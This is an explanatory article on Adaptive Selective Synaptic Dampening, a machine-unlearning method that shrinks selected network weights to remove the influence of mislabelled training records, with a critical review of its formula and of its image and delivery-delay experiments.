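# Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening: removing data-entry errors from trained models

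## What can be done when a trained model has learned from data-entry errors?

Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening (ASSD) weakens the influence of wrong training records on a trained neural network, without retraining it and without any settings for the user to tune. *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (Stefan Schoepf, Jack Foster and Alexandra Brintrup, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on a logistics problem, predicting whether an order will arrive early, on time or late. ASSD is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen records had never been in its training data.

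Suppose a retailer trains a network to predict delays from 100,000 past orders. Each record holds some features of the order (supplier, product, route, date) and a label, the delivery status that a clerk typed in when the goods arrived. In 1,000 of the records, the clerk entered the wrong status, such as "on time" for a late delivery. Each of these records is a label error, meaning that the order is real and its features are correct but its label is wrong.

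During training, a program compares the network's prediction for each order with the recorded status and slightly adjusts the network's weights, its tunable numbers, to narrow the gap. The program treats a mistyped status the same way as a true one, so a late delivery entered as on time shifts the weights toward "on time" for that order. If the same supplier has hundreds of correctly entered orders, they mostly outweigh the error. But a large network has spare capacity, so with more training it can also fit the exception, which researchers call memorisation, using whatever combination of features singles out the wrong record.

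Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that deep networks can reach 100% accuracy on their training data even when the labels are assigned at random and so have no pattern to learn. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) starts from this finding, and *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to datasets in which only some of the labels are random. Networks also tend to fit correct records earlier in training than wrong ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), an image network memorised human annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial mistakes at the same rate, which is a reason for some caution about any test that inserts errors at random.

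Memorised errors do harm when a new order resembles an old mislabelled one and the network gives it the same wrong status. It is less clear how much harm they do. Some researchers have held that deep learning is naturally robust to label errors. This is plausible for scattered errors, because the correct records around each one outnumber it. It is less plausible for a mistake that recurs under the same circumstances, because in the data it looks just like a rule.

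### How common are label errors?

Schoepf and colleagues begin by citing an average label-error rate of 3.3% across ten widely used datasets. The figure comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined test sets, the records researchers hold back to grade a model, whereas ASSD deals with errors in the training data from which a model learns. (Three of the ten datasets had no separate test set, so the study used the whole dataset.) An algorithm flagged doubtful labels, and five paid reviewers checked each flagged record sent for review. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five endorsed it, and about half of the flagged labels failed. Nobody reviewed the unflagged labels, so 3.3% is a minimum. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw,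 a set of doodles.

Later recounts have mostly found higher error rates. For ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 6%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report about 12% in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, after trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares that relabelling with an older one and finds error rates of 11.1% using the new labels and 15.7% using the old. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the measured error rate depends partly on who does the checking. For CIFAR-10, a simpler image set, Guo's figure is 0.8%. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of the pedestrian annotations in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, are missing or inaccurate.

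All of these audits cover images, text or sound, and a reviewer can look at a photograph again. Comparable audits of delivery records are hard to find. The ASSD paper cites manual entry in Excel sheets as the reason for the work but gives no error rate. The available evidence shows more about how common manual entry is than about how often it causes errors. In inFlow Inventory's 2026 survey, *state of inventory management 2026*, 84.8% of businesses tracked their stock in spreadsheets and 27.0% on paper. Food Logistics' *48% of Food and Beverage Suppliers Still Rely on Manual Spreadsheets* reported a survey by the software company TraceGains, in which 48% of food and drink suppliers used manual spreadsheets and 39% named data-entry errors as a problem. Both surveys come from firms that sell software to replace spreadsheets.

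DeHoratius and Raman (2008) found in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* that 65% of nearly 370,000 stock records at one retailer were inaccurate. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in delivery labels, because theft and misplaced goods also make stock counts wrong, and a count that is off by one is a much milder error than a late delivery entered as on time.

Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023) describe cases that show how these errors arise in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*. One company's prediction system flagged goods due on Fridays as three days late. The goods had often arrived on time, but the warehouse had fewer workers on Fridays and nobody logged them until Monday. If the analysts had not noticed, suppliers who delivered on Fridays would have looked like poor performers. In another case, operators had to enter the cause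 of each production stoppage on a screen. They almost never chose "operator error" and usually left the default, "random stoppage". Unlike typing slips, both errors follow a pattern that a network can learn.

*Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* uses the public dataset DataCo for its delay test. According to *SynDelay* (Xu, Long and Brintrup, 2025), DataCo "suffers from noise, inconsistencies, and limited documentation". Any errors inserted for the test were therefore added to an unknown number already in the data.

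### Five choices once the errors are known

The retailer's delay predictor is already in use when an audit finds the 1,000 wrong entries. In the notation of the unlearning literature, D is the full training set of 100,000 orders. The forget set D_f holds the records whose influence the retailer wants to remove, here the 1,000 known label errors. The retain set D_r = D \ D_f holds the other 99,000 orders. The retailer has five options, which differ in what they require.

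| Choice | Correct labels? | Stored data | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the model | No | None | None |
| Retrain from scratch | No | The whole retain set | A full training run |
| Fine-tune | No | The retain set | A short extra run |
| Edit in the correct labels | Yes, for each wrong record | The wrong records | A targeted update |
| Unlearn with ASSD | No | The forget set and one stored number per weight | One calculation on the forget set, no training |

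Keeping the model is reasonable if the errors are few and scattered. Retraining is the cleanest remedy, because a new model that was not trained on the 1,000 records cannot have memorised them. Schoepf and colleagues object that retraining takes time and, for large models, a lot of money. The objection is fair for their largest network, which had 85 million weights. It is weaker for a delay predictor, because the smallest one they used had about 4,500 weights, and a network of that size trains quickly on ordinary hardware. They also count redeployment among the drawbacks of retraining, but a fine-tuned or edited model has to be redeployed too.

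Fine-tuning means training the existing model a little longer on the retain set. In the ASSD tests, this took a single extra pass through the data. Fine-tuning is familiar and takes little compute, but it doesn't target the wrong records. It reinforces the correct orders, and the memorised errors may or may not fade as a result.

Model editing steers the network's answers for particular records toward the correct ones, so someone has to know the correct answers, and often nobody does. Even for photographs, which anyone can inspect again, the reviewers Northcutt and colleagues hired agreed on a single replacement label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors they confirmed. For IMDb film reviews, they agreed on 173 of 725. A past delivery is even harder to check because only the paperwork remains. For example, an item due on Friday and logged on Monday may have arrived on either day, and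 the entry alone doesn't show which.

Shipping is a similar case, because crews type their vessel's status, destination and expected arrival time into its tracking system by hand, while sensors record its speed. *Data Processing Framework for Ship Performance Analysis* (2022) points out that if the status reads "moored" while the ship is moving, the entry is out of date and the other typed fields become suspect too. The sensor data can reveal a bad record but not the true arrival time. Guessing that time is risky, since the KITTI study found that poor corrections can add more errors than they remove.

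ASSD is meant for cases where the retailer knows that a label is wrong, does not know what it should have been, and wants the record's influence gone. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. To find them, it needs an importance value for every weight, an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the model's fit to a set of records. The retailer calculates these values once over the full training set and can then delete the orders. If the orders are deleted before this calculation, ASSD is no longer an option. Many other unlearning methods train on the forgotten records with random or deliberately wrong labels. Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening rejects that approach for removing data-entry errors.

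A lack of correct labels is not enough reason to choose ASSD, because retraining and fine-tuning can also work without them. ASSD differs in that it also needs no further training and does not require keeping the old orders. A retailer with a small network and a complete archive has much less reason to use it.

### Unlearning for privacy and unlearning for correction

Most unlearning research grew out of privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that repairing the damage from bad data is a different problem, which they called corrective unlearning. It covers both deliberate tampering and honest labelling mistakes.

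Records removed for privacy reasons are accurate, but they contain someone's personal data. Unlearning succeeds if nobody can distinguish the resulting model from one retrained without those records. A common check is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Unlearning usually reduces the model's accuracy somewhat because it removes good information.

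In the corrective case the records are bad, and removing their influence ought to make predictions better. Whether an outsider can still detect that a mistyped order was once in the training data is of no interest. Goel and colleagues measure success by two accuracies. Let A be the kind of input on which the bad data does its damage, M the model after unlearning, and y the true label of an input x. Then

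Acc_corr = Pr[ M(x) = y | x ∈ A ]

Acc_retain = Pr[ M(x) = y | x ∉ A ]

The aim is to raise Acc_corr without lowering Acc_retain. With the Friday mistake, A is the set of orders due on a Friday. Random slips have no such region, so the sensible measure is accuracy on all new orders. The ASSD paper uses this measure for its delay predictor and membership inference for its image benchmarks. A good membership inference score is evidence about privacy, but it is little evidence of how accurate the retailer's forecasts will be next month.

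Retraining also loses its special standing in the corrective case. A customer who asks for deletion says exactly which records to delete, but an audit may miss some of the wrong entries. Suppose it finds only 600 of the 1,000 wrong entries, a discovery rate of 60%. The retain set then has 99,400 orders, 400 of them wrong, and a model retrained on it learns those 400 errors again. Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer the gold standard when some of the bad data stays hidden, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) adopts the same view. In the KITTI study, up to 66% of the label errors escaped detection. Schoepf and colleagues, by contrast, define the retain set as the part of the data without errors, which in effect assumes a discovery rate of 100%.

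### The authors and their papers

ASSD came out of a group that studies supply chains. The Institute for Manufacturing's *People* page lists Schoepf and Foster as doctoral members of Alexandra Brintrup's Supply Chain AI Lab at Cambridge. The three had already written *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023), which they posted in August 2023 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. It introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), the method that ASSD extends. SSD required its user to choose two settings, and a poor choice could fail to remove the data's influence or ruin the model. ASSD followed on 6 February 2024 with a rule that chooses the settings automatically.

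Later that year, *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) addressed the case in which only some of the bad data is known. It was published in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research*. ASSD itself seems to have remained a preprint. In April 2025, the *Stefan Schoepf* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed it only as a preprint. It is also absent from the *Schoepf, Stefan* page of ML Anthology, which covers machine-learning venues, though that page includes a 2026 conference paper by Schoepf, Brintrup and others on unlearning corrupted data.

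## How does ASSD choose which weights to shrink, and by how much?

ASSD and SSD both shrink the weights that matter far more to the wrong records than to the training data as a whole. The only difference is that SSD requires the user to decide what counts as "far more", while ASSD calculates it from the number of records to forget.

### Measuring a weight's importance

Given an order, the retailer's network assigns a probability to each delivery status. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded status, called the log-likelihood, shows how well the network fits that record. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes when that weight moves slightly. A weight's importance for a set of records S is the average of its squared gradients:

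F_i(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ ( ∂ ln p(y | x) / ∂w_i )²

The sum runs over all records in S, where x stands for a record's features, y for its recorded label, and w_i for the weight in question. Squaring keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling. If one record has a gradient of +2 and another has −2, their average is 0 even though the weight matters for both, while the average of their squares is 4.

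These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard tool in statistics. Near the best fit, they approximate how sharply the fit worsens as each weight moves away from its trained value. Foster and colleagues use them because measuring that sharpness directly takes a lot of computation, while gradients come from the same calculation used in ordinary training.

However, sensitivity is an imperfect measure of memorisation. In a standard classifier, a record's gradients shrink toward zero as the network becomes certain of the recorded label. The squared gradient with respect to the network's raw score for that label is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives the label. This value is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0001 when p is 0.99. A wrong status that the network has memorised perfectly therefore adds little to the importances for the forget set, and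 errors it has only half learned can dominate them. Schoepf and colleagues did not test fully memorised and half-learned errors separately.

The reference code for SSD also has a flaw. It averages the gradients within each batch of records before squaring them, as Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. If the two orders above landed in the same batch, the code would give the weight an importance of 0 instead of 4. The importances therefore depend on how the program shuffles the records into batches. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) describe their published code for Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening as an extension to SSD, so it probably has the same flaw.

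### How SSD selects and shrinks weights

SSD divides each weight's importance for the forget set by its importance for the full training set. This gives the importance ratio:

r_i = F_i(D_f) / F_i(D)

If the ratio is no higher than a threshold, alpha, SSD leaves the weight alone. If it is higher, SSD multiplies the weight by

min( lambda × F_i(D) / F_i(D_f), 1 )

which is the same as min(lambda / r_i, 1). Alpha determines which weights shrink, and lambda determines how strongly. The cap of 1 prevents a large lambda from making a weight grow.

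Suppose alpha is 10 and lambda is 1, and take three weights that all start at 0.80:

| Importance, forget set | Importance, all data | Ratio | Multiplier | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | none | 0.80 |
| 0.22 | 0.02 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.032 |

Foster and colleagues developed this rule from two cruder ones. Setting every weight with any importance for the forget set to zero would destroy the network, because nearly all weights have some. Zeroing only the weights above a threshold is better, but it treats a weight just over the threshold like one far beyond it, so the user has to set the threshold high to protect the model, and too few weights change for it to forget. Shrinking each weight in proportion to its ratio is meant to reduce this problem.

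With these settings, every selected weight loses more than 90% of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 9.9 loses nothing. The small remainder still seems to matter. When Schoepf and colleagues searched over many settings, the only value of lambda that clearly hurt accuracy was 0, which zeroes the selected weights. Their explanation is that a zeroed weight can behave like a dead neuron.

ASSD compares the forget set with the full training set rather than the retain set. The retain set changes whenever an audit turns up new errors, but the full set does not, so a single calculation over the full set is enough. In a timing test by Foster and colleagues, storing the results of that calculation in advance saved 84% of SSD's own computing time.

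They justify the substitution by noting that the two sets are nearly identical when the forget set is small. This holds for most weights but not for the ones SSD is looking for, because the full set contains the forget set. If s is the share of records to forget, then

F_i(D) = s × F_i(D_f) + (1 − s) × F_i(D_r)

and the importance ratio can never exceed 1/s. For the retailer's 1,000 errors, s is 0.01 and the ceiling is 100, even for a weight that matters to nothing except the errors. If 10% of the orders were wrong, the ceiling would be 10, and SSD with an alpha of 10 would change no weights at all. (This assumes exact importances. Averaging within batches can push ratios past the ceiling.) The substitution does keep the weights in the same order, since a weight that ranks higher against the retain set also ranks higher against the full set.

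### Why a threshold set by hand can fail

The ceiling is one reason not to reuse a threshold across tasks, and the image experiments give others. Foster and colleagues searched for good settings on only two classes of photographs and then applied them more widely. For ResNet18, an image network with 11 million weights, they used an alpha of 10 on the CIFAR photographs and 50 on celebrity faces. For the larger Vision Transformer, they used 5 or 25, depending on the task. When they removed the class "baby" from ResNet18 with an alpha of 10, accuracy on the remaining photographs fell from 76% to 44%. With an alpha of 20, it was 73%.

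Schoepf and colleagues compared how a network forgets the same photographs of rockets under two labelling schemes. In CIFAR-100, "rocket" is its own class. CIFAR-20 sorts the photographs into 20 broader classes, and the rockets are part of a vehicle class. The workable range for alpha was about 10 to 80 in CIFAR-100 and about 5 to 25 in CIFAR-20. Below the range, SSD shrinks so many weights that accuracy on the other photographs drops. Above it, SSD changes too little, and a membership inference attack begins to detect that the rockets were in the training data.

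The two ranges overlap between 10 and 25, so they don't show that a single threshold must fail. The "baby" result is stronger evidence against a single threshold, since an alpha that worked for other classes in the same dataset and network ruined the model. The right threshold can also depend on the software. When Lanyon and colleagues corrected the batch calculation but kept an alpha of 10, the variance across trained networks in accuracy on forgotten classes rose from about 0.1 to about 455 squared percentage points. They recommend retuning alpha for the corrected code.

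Tuning means running the unlearning many times and checking accuracy on data after each run. A retailer that has deleted its old orders, which SSD allows, would have little data left for these checks, so it would need an automatic rule.

### How ASSD sets the threshold

Schoepf and colleagues base their rule on three assumptions. One is that lambda can stay at 1, leaving only alpha to choose. Their evidence is the search above, in which lambda had little effect on accuracy or the membership inference attack unless it was 0. That search covered one class, rockets in CIFAR-100, and one network. In their earlier SSD experiments, they had set lambda to 0.1 for faces.

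ASSD also assumes that data have a long tail, meaning a few very common kinds of case and many rare ones. This draws on Vitaly Feldman's 2019 argument that networks have to memorise rare examples to predict well. If he is right, some weights should specialise in rare records, and those are the weights to look for. But a long tail describes how often different cases occur, not how many weights a network uses to memorise each one.

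Finally, ASSD assumes that the number of weights to change grows more slowly than the number of records to forget, because similar records share weights. Forgetting all the rockets together should take fewer changes than the total for forgetting each one separately. This is plausible for rockets but less obvious for random typing errors, which may have nothing in common. The paper argues for this overlap but does not measure it.

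From these assumptions they move to a formula with a logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then flattens:

p = 100 − log( 1 + 100 × |D_f| / |D| )

The fraction is the share of records to forget, and multiplying it by 100 turns it into a percentage. Alpha is then the p-th percentile of the importance ratios, so p% of them fall below it. ASSD shrinks the remaining weights, which have the highest ratios.

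For the retailer, with 1,000 known errors among 100,000 orders, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Calculate every weight's importance for the 100,000 orders and store the results. The retailer can now delete the correct orders.
2. Calculate every weight's importance for the 1,000 wrong orders.
3. Calculate p. The errors make up 1% of the data, so with natural logarithms p is 100 − ln 2, or about 99.31.
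4. Sort the importance ratios and set alpha to the value at that percentile.
5. Multiply each weight whose ratio is above alpha by 1 divided by its ratio, or by 1 if the ratio is below 1.

In a network of 4,500 weights, this selects about 31. The sorting in step 4 is the only notable work ASSD adds to SSD, and it takes far less computation than calculating the importances.

Schoepf and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms are the likelier reading, because a plain "log" has that meaning in the usual Python libraries for numerical work. The choice makes a difference of more than a factor of two:

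| Records to forget | Weights selected (natural log) | Weights selected (base 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.69% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 1.79% | 0.78% |
| 10% | 2.40% | 1.04% |

Anyone reimplementing the method should confirm the base in the published code. The paper also prints the ratio in the equation for alpha upside down, with the importance for all data on top. Taken literally, the equation would set alpha from the weights that matter least to the forget set, and p would no longer fix the share of weights selected. The selection rule only makes sense with the forget-set importance on top, and the paper's description of selecting overly specialised weights supports that reading.

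The printed algorithm also takes the minimum of the shrunken weight and the original weight, whereas the equations cap the multiplier. The result is the same for positive weights, but a literal implementation of the algorithm would never shrink a negative weight. For example, a multiplier of 0.04 would shrink a weight of −0.80 to −0.032, but the minimum of −0.032 and −0.80 is −0.80, so the weight stays unchanged.

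In the table, raising the errors from 1% to 10% of the data multiplies the number of selected weights by about three and a half. Below 1%, the number of selected weights grows almost in proportion to the errors. The formula can also select fewer weights than a threshold set by hand. Foster and colleagues changed 1.7% of the weights when they used SSD to forget the rockets in CIFAR-100, which are 1% of the photographs. With natural logarithms, ASSD would select 0.69%.

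None of the three assumptions leads to these exact numbers. A formula that counted errors per thousand records instead of per hundred would also flatten out, but it would select 2.4% of the weights for the retailer's errors. So ASSD still has settings with values fixed in advance, and only tests can show how widely those values work.

### What is adaptive about ASSD?

The share of weights that ASSD selects depends only on the size of the forget set relative to the training set. Suppose two retailers each have 100,000 orders, including 1,000 errors to forget. One retailer's errors are scattered typing slips, and the other's are Friday deliveries that the warehouse logged on Monday. The network may have learned the two kinds of error with different weights, or with different numbers of weights, but ASSD selects 0.69% of the weights for both retailers. It would select the same share for 1,000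 correct orders, or for errors that the network had never memorised.

Which weights ASSD selects and how much it shrinks them depend on the data. If the top 0.69% of ratios start at 14, alpha is 14 and the selected weights keep at most 7% of their value. If they start at 3, a selected weight can keep as much as a third. A forget set that closely resembles the rest of the data will tend to have ratios near 1, so ASSD will change the network less. A fixed multiplier would not provide this safeguard. However, the size of the forget set reflects only the errors that people have found.

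Fixing the share also limits the damage. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) point out in *UnAct* that a fixed threshold like SSD's sets no limit on how many weights it selects. They had networks forget a whole CIFAR-10 class when only five photographs of it were available. On their measure of distance from a retrained model, SSD ended up 90 points away, while their own method, which selects a fixed share of a network's internal units, ended up 0.21 points away. For five photographs out of 50,000, ASSD would select only about 1,100 of ResNet18's 11 million weights.

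That limit may not be enough to make ASSD work with so few records. Muizz and colleagues compared their method with SSD, not ASSD, but even when they chose SSD's best threshold in hindsight for each number of photographs, SSD still did worse than their method. The importances themselves may be unreliable when they are calculated from only five records, and ASSD uses the same importances, so a retailer with a handful of known errors has reason to be careful.

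The formula is a rule of thumb, with no mathematical guarantee that ASSD removes the errors' influence or preserves accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues consider a universal guarantee practically out of reach because networks and data vary so much. ASSD also omits repair training, which means extra passes over correct records to restore lost accuracy. The researchers attribute the accuracy drops they saw at high error rates to this omission. Repair training would be easy to add, but the retailer would then have to keep the old orders.

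Without repair, damage can build up over repeated corrections. Foster and colleagues expect SSD to handle only a limited number of requests before accuracy starts to fall. With ASSD, splitting the work into rounds makes this slightly worse. Unlearning 1,000 errors at once selects 0.69% of the weights, while ten rounds of 100 select up to 0.95% in total, and a weight selected in several rounds shrinks each time. A retailer whose audit is still under way can avoid this by keeping the original network and all the wrong records found so far, and applying ASSD to the original with the full list each time.

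## How well did ASSD perform in its authors' tests?

On standard image benchmarks, ASSD forgot photographs about as reliably as SSD, without manual tuning. In the delay test, the only one with wrong labels, it usually raised accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, but it damaged the largest network when at least 7.5% of the labels were wrong. Schoepf and colleagues did not check whether forgetting correct orders would have helped just as much, so it is unclear whether removing the errors produced the gains.

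### Forgetting photographs

The image benchmarks come from the SSD experiments of Foster and colleagues. A trained ResNet18 or Vision Transformer has to forget a whole class of photographs, a subclass within a broader class, or photographs picked at random. These tests add no wrong labels, so they concern privacy rather than error correction. They measure accuracy on the photographs to keep, accuracy on the photographs to forget, and the share of forgotten photographs that a membership inference attack still identifies as training data.

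| Task | Accuracy on | Original | Retrained | SSD | ASSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class "baby", ResNet18 | Kept photographs | 76.38% | 73.10% | 44.05% | 76.10% |
| Class "electrical devices", Vision Transformer | Forgotten photographs | 95.03% | 0% | 53.53% | 0% |
| Subclass "sea", ResNet18 | Forgotten photographs | 96.27% | 91.47% | 75.35% | 34.20% |
| Subclass "baby", Vision Transformer | Forgotten photographs | 96.44% | 93.23% | 94.10% | 40.71% |

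ASSD did best at removing whole classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% in every test, as it does with retraining. ASSD also avoided SSD's failure on the CIFAR-100 class "baby", lowering ResNet18's accuracy on the other photographs by only 0.3 points. In other tests, ASSD sometimes did more damage than SSD. When ResNet18 forgot natural scenes, ASSD lowered its accuracy on the other photographs from 82.10% to 79.32%, while SSD did not lower it.

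ASSD tends to forget too much when it removes a subclass. CIFAR-20 groups sea photographs with other landscapes, so a network retrained without them still classifies 91.47% of them correctly. After ASSD, ResNet18 classifies only 34.20% correctly. The membership inference attack identifies 2.60% of the sea photographs as training data after ASSD, compared with 52.09% after retraining.

Schoepf and colleagues present the sea result as stronger unlearning. But they also treat the retrained network as the ideal, and they cite a warning that forgetting far more than retraining does can draw attention to the missing data. In all ten subclass tests, the network was less accurate on the forgotten photographs after ASSD than after retraining. SSD came closer to the retrained network in six tests, ASSD in one, and they tied in three. If the retailer's model forgot too much, it could make worse predictions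 for real orders that resemble the mislabelled ones.

The benchmark using random photographs can hardly distinguish forgetting from doing nothing, though it ought to be the most relevant one, since Schoepf and colleagues classify error removal as a kind of random forgetting. The original ResNet18 and the version changed by ASSD both classify 95.30% of the chosen photographs correctly. Retraining without them gives 94.10%. The scores are close because so many similar photographs remain in the training data that the network doesn't depend on any particular one.

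Most of the class and subclass results have a reported spread of ±0.00, but so do the original networks, which suggests that every run started from the same trained network. To investigate what this practice can hide, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet18 networks that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then ran each unlearning method ten times on every network.

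When SSD's original code removed whole classes, the variance in accuracy on the kept classes averaged about 120 squared percentage points between trained networks, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. The variance between repeated runs from the same network was only about 40. The authors calculated that estimating SSD's average accuracy on the kept classes to within half a point would take nearly 2,000 trained networks on average, though the number varies greatly by class.

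Lanyon and colleagues did not test ASSD, which may be steadier because it fixes the share of weights it changes. Still, the "baby" comparison appears to rest on one trained network. With a different starting point, SSD might not have failed, or ASSD might have.

### Where do the delivery labels come from?

DataCo, the dataset used in the delay test, contains 180,519 order records. Constante, Silva and Pereira (2019), in *DataCo SMART SUPPLY CHAIN FOR BIG DATA ANALYSIS*, attribute it to DataCo Global, a company that sells clothing, sports goods and electronics. They do not explain in their description how the delivery labels were created.

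A formula probably produced the delay labels. Li (2026), in *When Does Machine Learning Beat Value Sorting?*, defined delay as the actual delivery date minus the scheduled one and counted 103,400 late orders in DataCo. Xu and colleagues, who include Brintrup, built their synthetic dataset from an unnamed original that has as many rows as DataCo and 103,400 orders labelled "delayed". Xue, Huo and Wang (2026), in *EAGLE*, found that DataCo's separate flag for late-delivery risk follows from the scheduled shipping days. If a formula did produce the delay labels, nobody typed them in, and the delay test simulates data-entry errors in data that had no errors of that kind.

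The orders themselves may not be real. Schoepf and colleagues call DataCo real-world data, but a beginners' tutorial from the software company Cloudera is set at "a made-up corporation called DataCo". The tutorial creates a table of website visits called "tokenized_access_logs", and the public dataset includes a file with the same name. Users of both are also encouraged to combine structured and unstructured data. These matches suggest that at least part of the dataset started as demonstration material, but they don't prove it.

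It is also unclear what information the networks received, because Schoepf and colleagues do not list their input columns. Xue and colleagues removed DataCo's delivery status and actual shipping days from their model's inputs because both columns give away the outcome. Schoepf and colleagues' networks reach 86–87% accuracy on new orders. *Supply Chain Delay Prediction (DataCo Dataset)*, a model description posted on Hugging Face, reports 73.43% for a model that excludes columns known only after shipping. Tree-based models reached only about 57% on Xu and colleagues' synthetic data, no better than always guessing "delayed", although the synthetic copy may have lost useful patterns.

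A network that received both the planned and the actual shipping days could work out almost every outcome, so 86–87% accuracy seems too low for the inputs to have fully revealed the outcome. They may have partly revealed it, which would make the accuracies too optimistic for a retailer that forecasts delays before shipping. The comparison between correction methods would still be fair, because all the networks had the same inputs.

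DataCo is also unusually easy to forecast. Li divided each of three delivery datasets into six consecutive periods. In DataCo the share of late orders stayed between 57% and 58%, while in a procurement dataset it ranged from about 2% to 16%. Li's models could predict how long delays would last in DataCo but not in the other two datasets. A network that works on older DataCo orders is therefore likely to work on newer ones, which may not be true of other companies' orders.

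### The delay test

Schoepf and colleagues set aside the latest 20% of orders for testing and randomly changed between 0.25% and 10% of the labels (early, on time or late) in the rest. If they used every row, they trained on about 144,000 orders and tested on about 36,000, and an error rate of 1% meant about 1,440 wrong labels. They repeated the test with 100 random selections of errors for each combination of error rate and network size. They trained a separate network for each selection, which makes this design more thorough than that of the image tests.

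The smallest of the three networks had two layers of 50 neurons, the next had three layers of 100, and the largest had five layers of 250. All trained for 25 epochs, or full passes through the data. Schoepf and colleagues chose the learning rate and the regularisation, which discourages overfitting, using data without inserted errors. A retailer that discovers its errors after training would not have had such clean data. Settings chosen using the faulty data might have limited memorisation from the start and left ASSD less to repair.

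Schoepf and colleagues then gave ASSD the complete list of errors and compared it with one epoch of fine-tuning on the correct orders. The learning rate had fallen to a little over a quarter of its starting value when fine-tuning began, so each adjustment was small. They report no results for longer fine-tuning, and they included no other unlearning method in the delay test, not even SSD. The table gives average accuracy on the test orders at three of the six error rates.

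| Errors | Network | Uncorrected | Fine-tuned | ASSD | Retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Largest | 86.00% | 86.21% | 86.61% | 86.77% |
| 1% | Middle | 86.38% | 86.87% | 86.96% | 87.24% |
| 1% | Smallest | 86.76% | 86.85% | 86.88% | 87.21% |
| 5% | Largest | 86.39% | 86.34% | 86.86% | 86.64% |
| 5% | Middle | 86.70% | 86.68% | 87.42% | 86.69% |
| 5% | Smallest | 87.07% | 87.06% | 87.47% | 87.24% |
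| 10% | Largest | 86.56% | 86.54% | 82.53% | 86.73% |
| 10% | Middle | 86.92% | 86.57% | 87.04% | 86.62% |
| 10% | Smallest | 87.25% | 87.06% | 87.13% | 87.01% |

ASSD had a higher average than fine-tuning in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and error rate, and a higher average than the uncorrected network in 14. The gains were always under one point. For the largest network at 1% errors, ASSD gained 0.61 points, or about 220 more correct predictions among 36,000 test orders. Its largest gain over an uncorrected network was 0.92 points, for the same network at 2.5% errors. That figure needs checking, because the paper prints the same ASSD result, 87.10 ± 0.25, for the middle network.

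The reported significance tests compare ASSD with the uncorrected network, not with fine-tuning. The difference is significant in 16 of the 18 settings, but ASSD did worse in three of those. One significant gain, for the largest network at 0.25% errors, is only 0.03 points, or about 11 orders. All 100 selections of wrong labels used the same orders, so the tests account for chance in which labels were wrong but don't show how the method would do on another company's data.

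The case for ASSD over fine-tuning therefore depends on the averages. At 1% errors, its average lead ranges from 0.40 points for the largest network to 0.03 for the smallest.

ASSD becomes risky at high error rates. The largest network's accuracy falls to 85.36% at 7.5% errors and 82.53% at 10%, about 1,450 fewer correct predictions than if the network were left alone. Schoepf and colleagues attribute this to the number of changes and the lack of repair training. They also say that such high error rates probably point to a fault in data collection, which the company should fix instead.

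The number of changed weights can't be the whole explanation. With natural logarithms, the share of weights ASSD selects rises only from about 1.8% at 5% errors to 2.4% at 10%, whatever the network's size. Yet at 10%, the middle network still gains slightly while the largest loses four points. In a five-layer network, damage in one layer may compound in the next, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of depth. A retailer would need orders with reliable labels to notice such a drop before using the changed network.

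### Why did accuracy rise when there were more errors?

In the delay test, the uncorrected networks became more accurate as Schoepf and colleagues added label errors, which should make predictions worse. The middle-sized network's accuracy rose from 86.34% at 0.25% errors to 86.92% at 10%, and networks of all three sizes improved at every step in between.

The network retrained without the errors beat the uncorrected one in all nine settings with error rates up to 2.5%, but in only four of nine with higher rates. At a 5% error rate, ASSD beat retraining by 0.73 points on the middle network. If ASSD only removed the influence of the errors, its results should approach those of retraining but not exceed them.

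Schoepf and colleagues suggest that the errors may make the network more robust, and that retraining performs worse because it discards part of the data. The robustness explanation is plausible because random wrong labels tend to make a network's predictions less overconfident, and engineers sometimes soften correct labels for the same reason.

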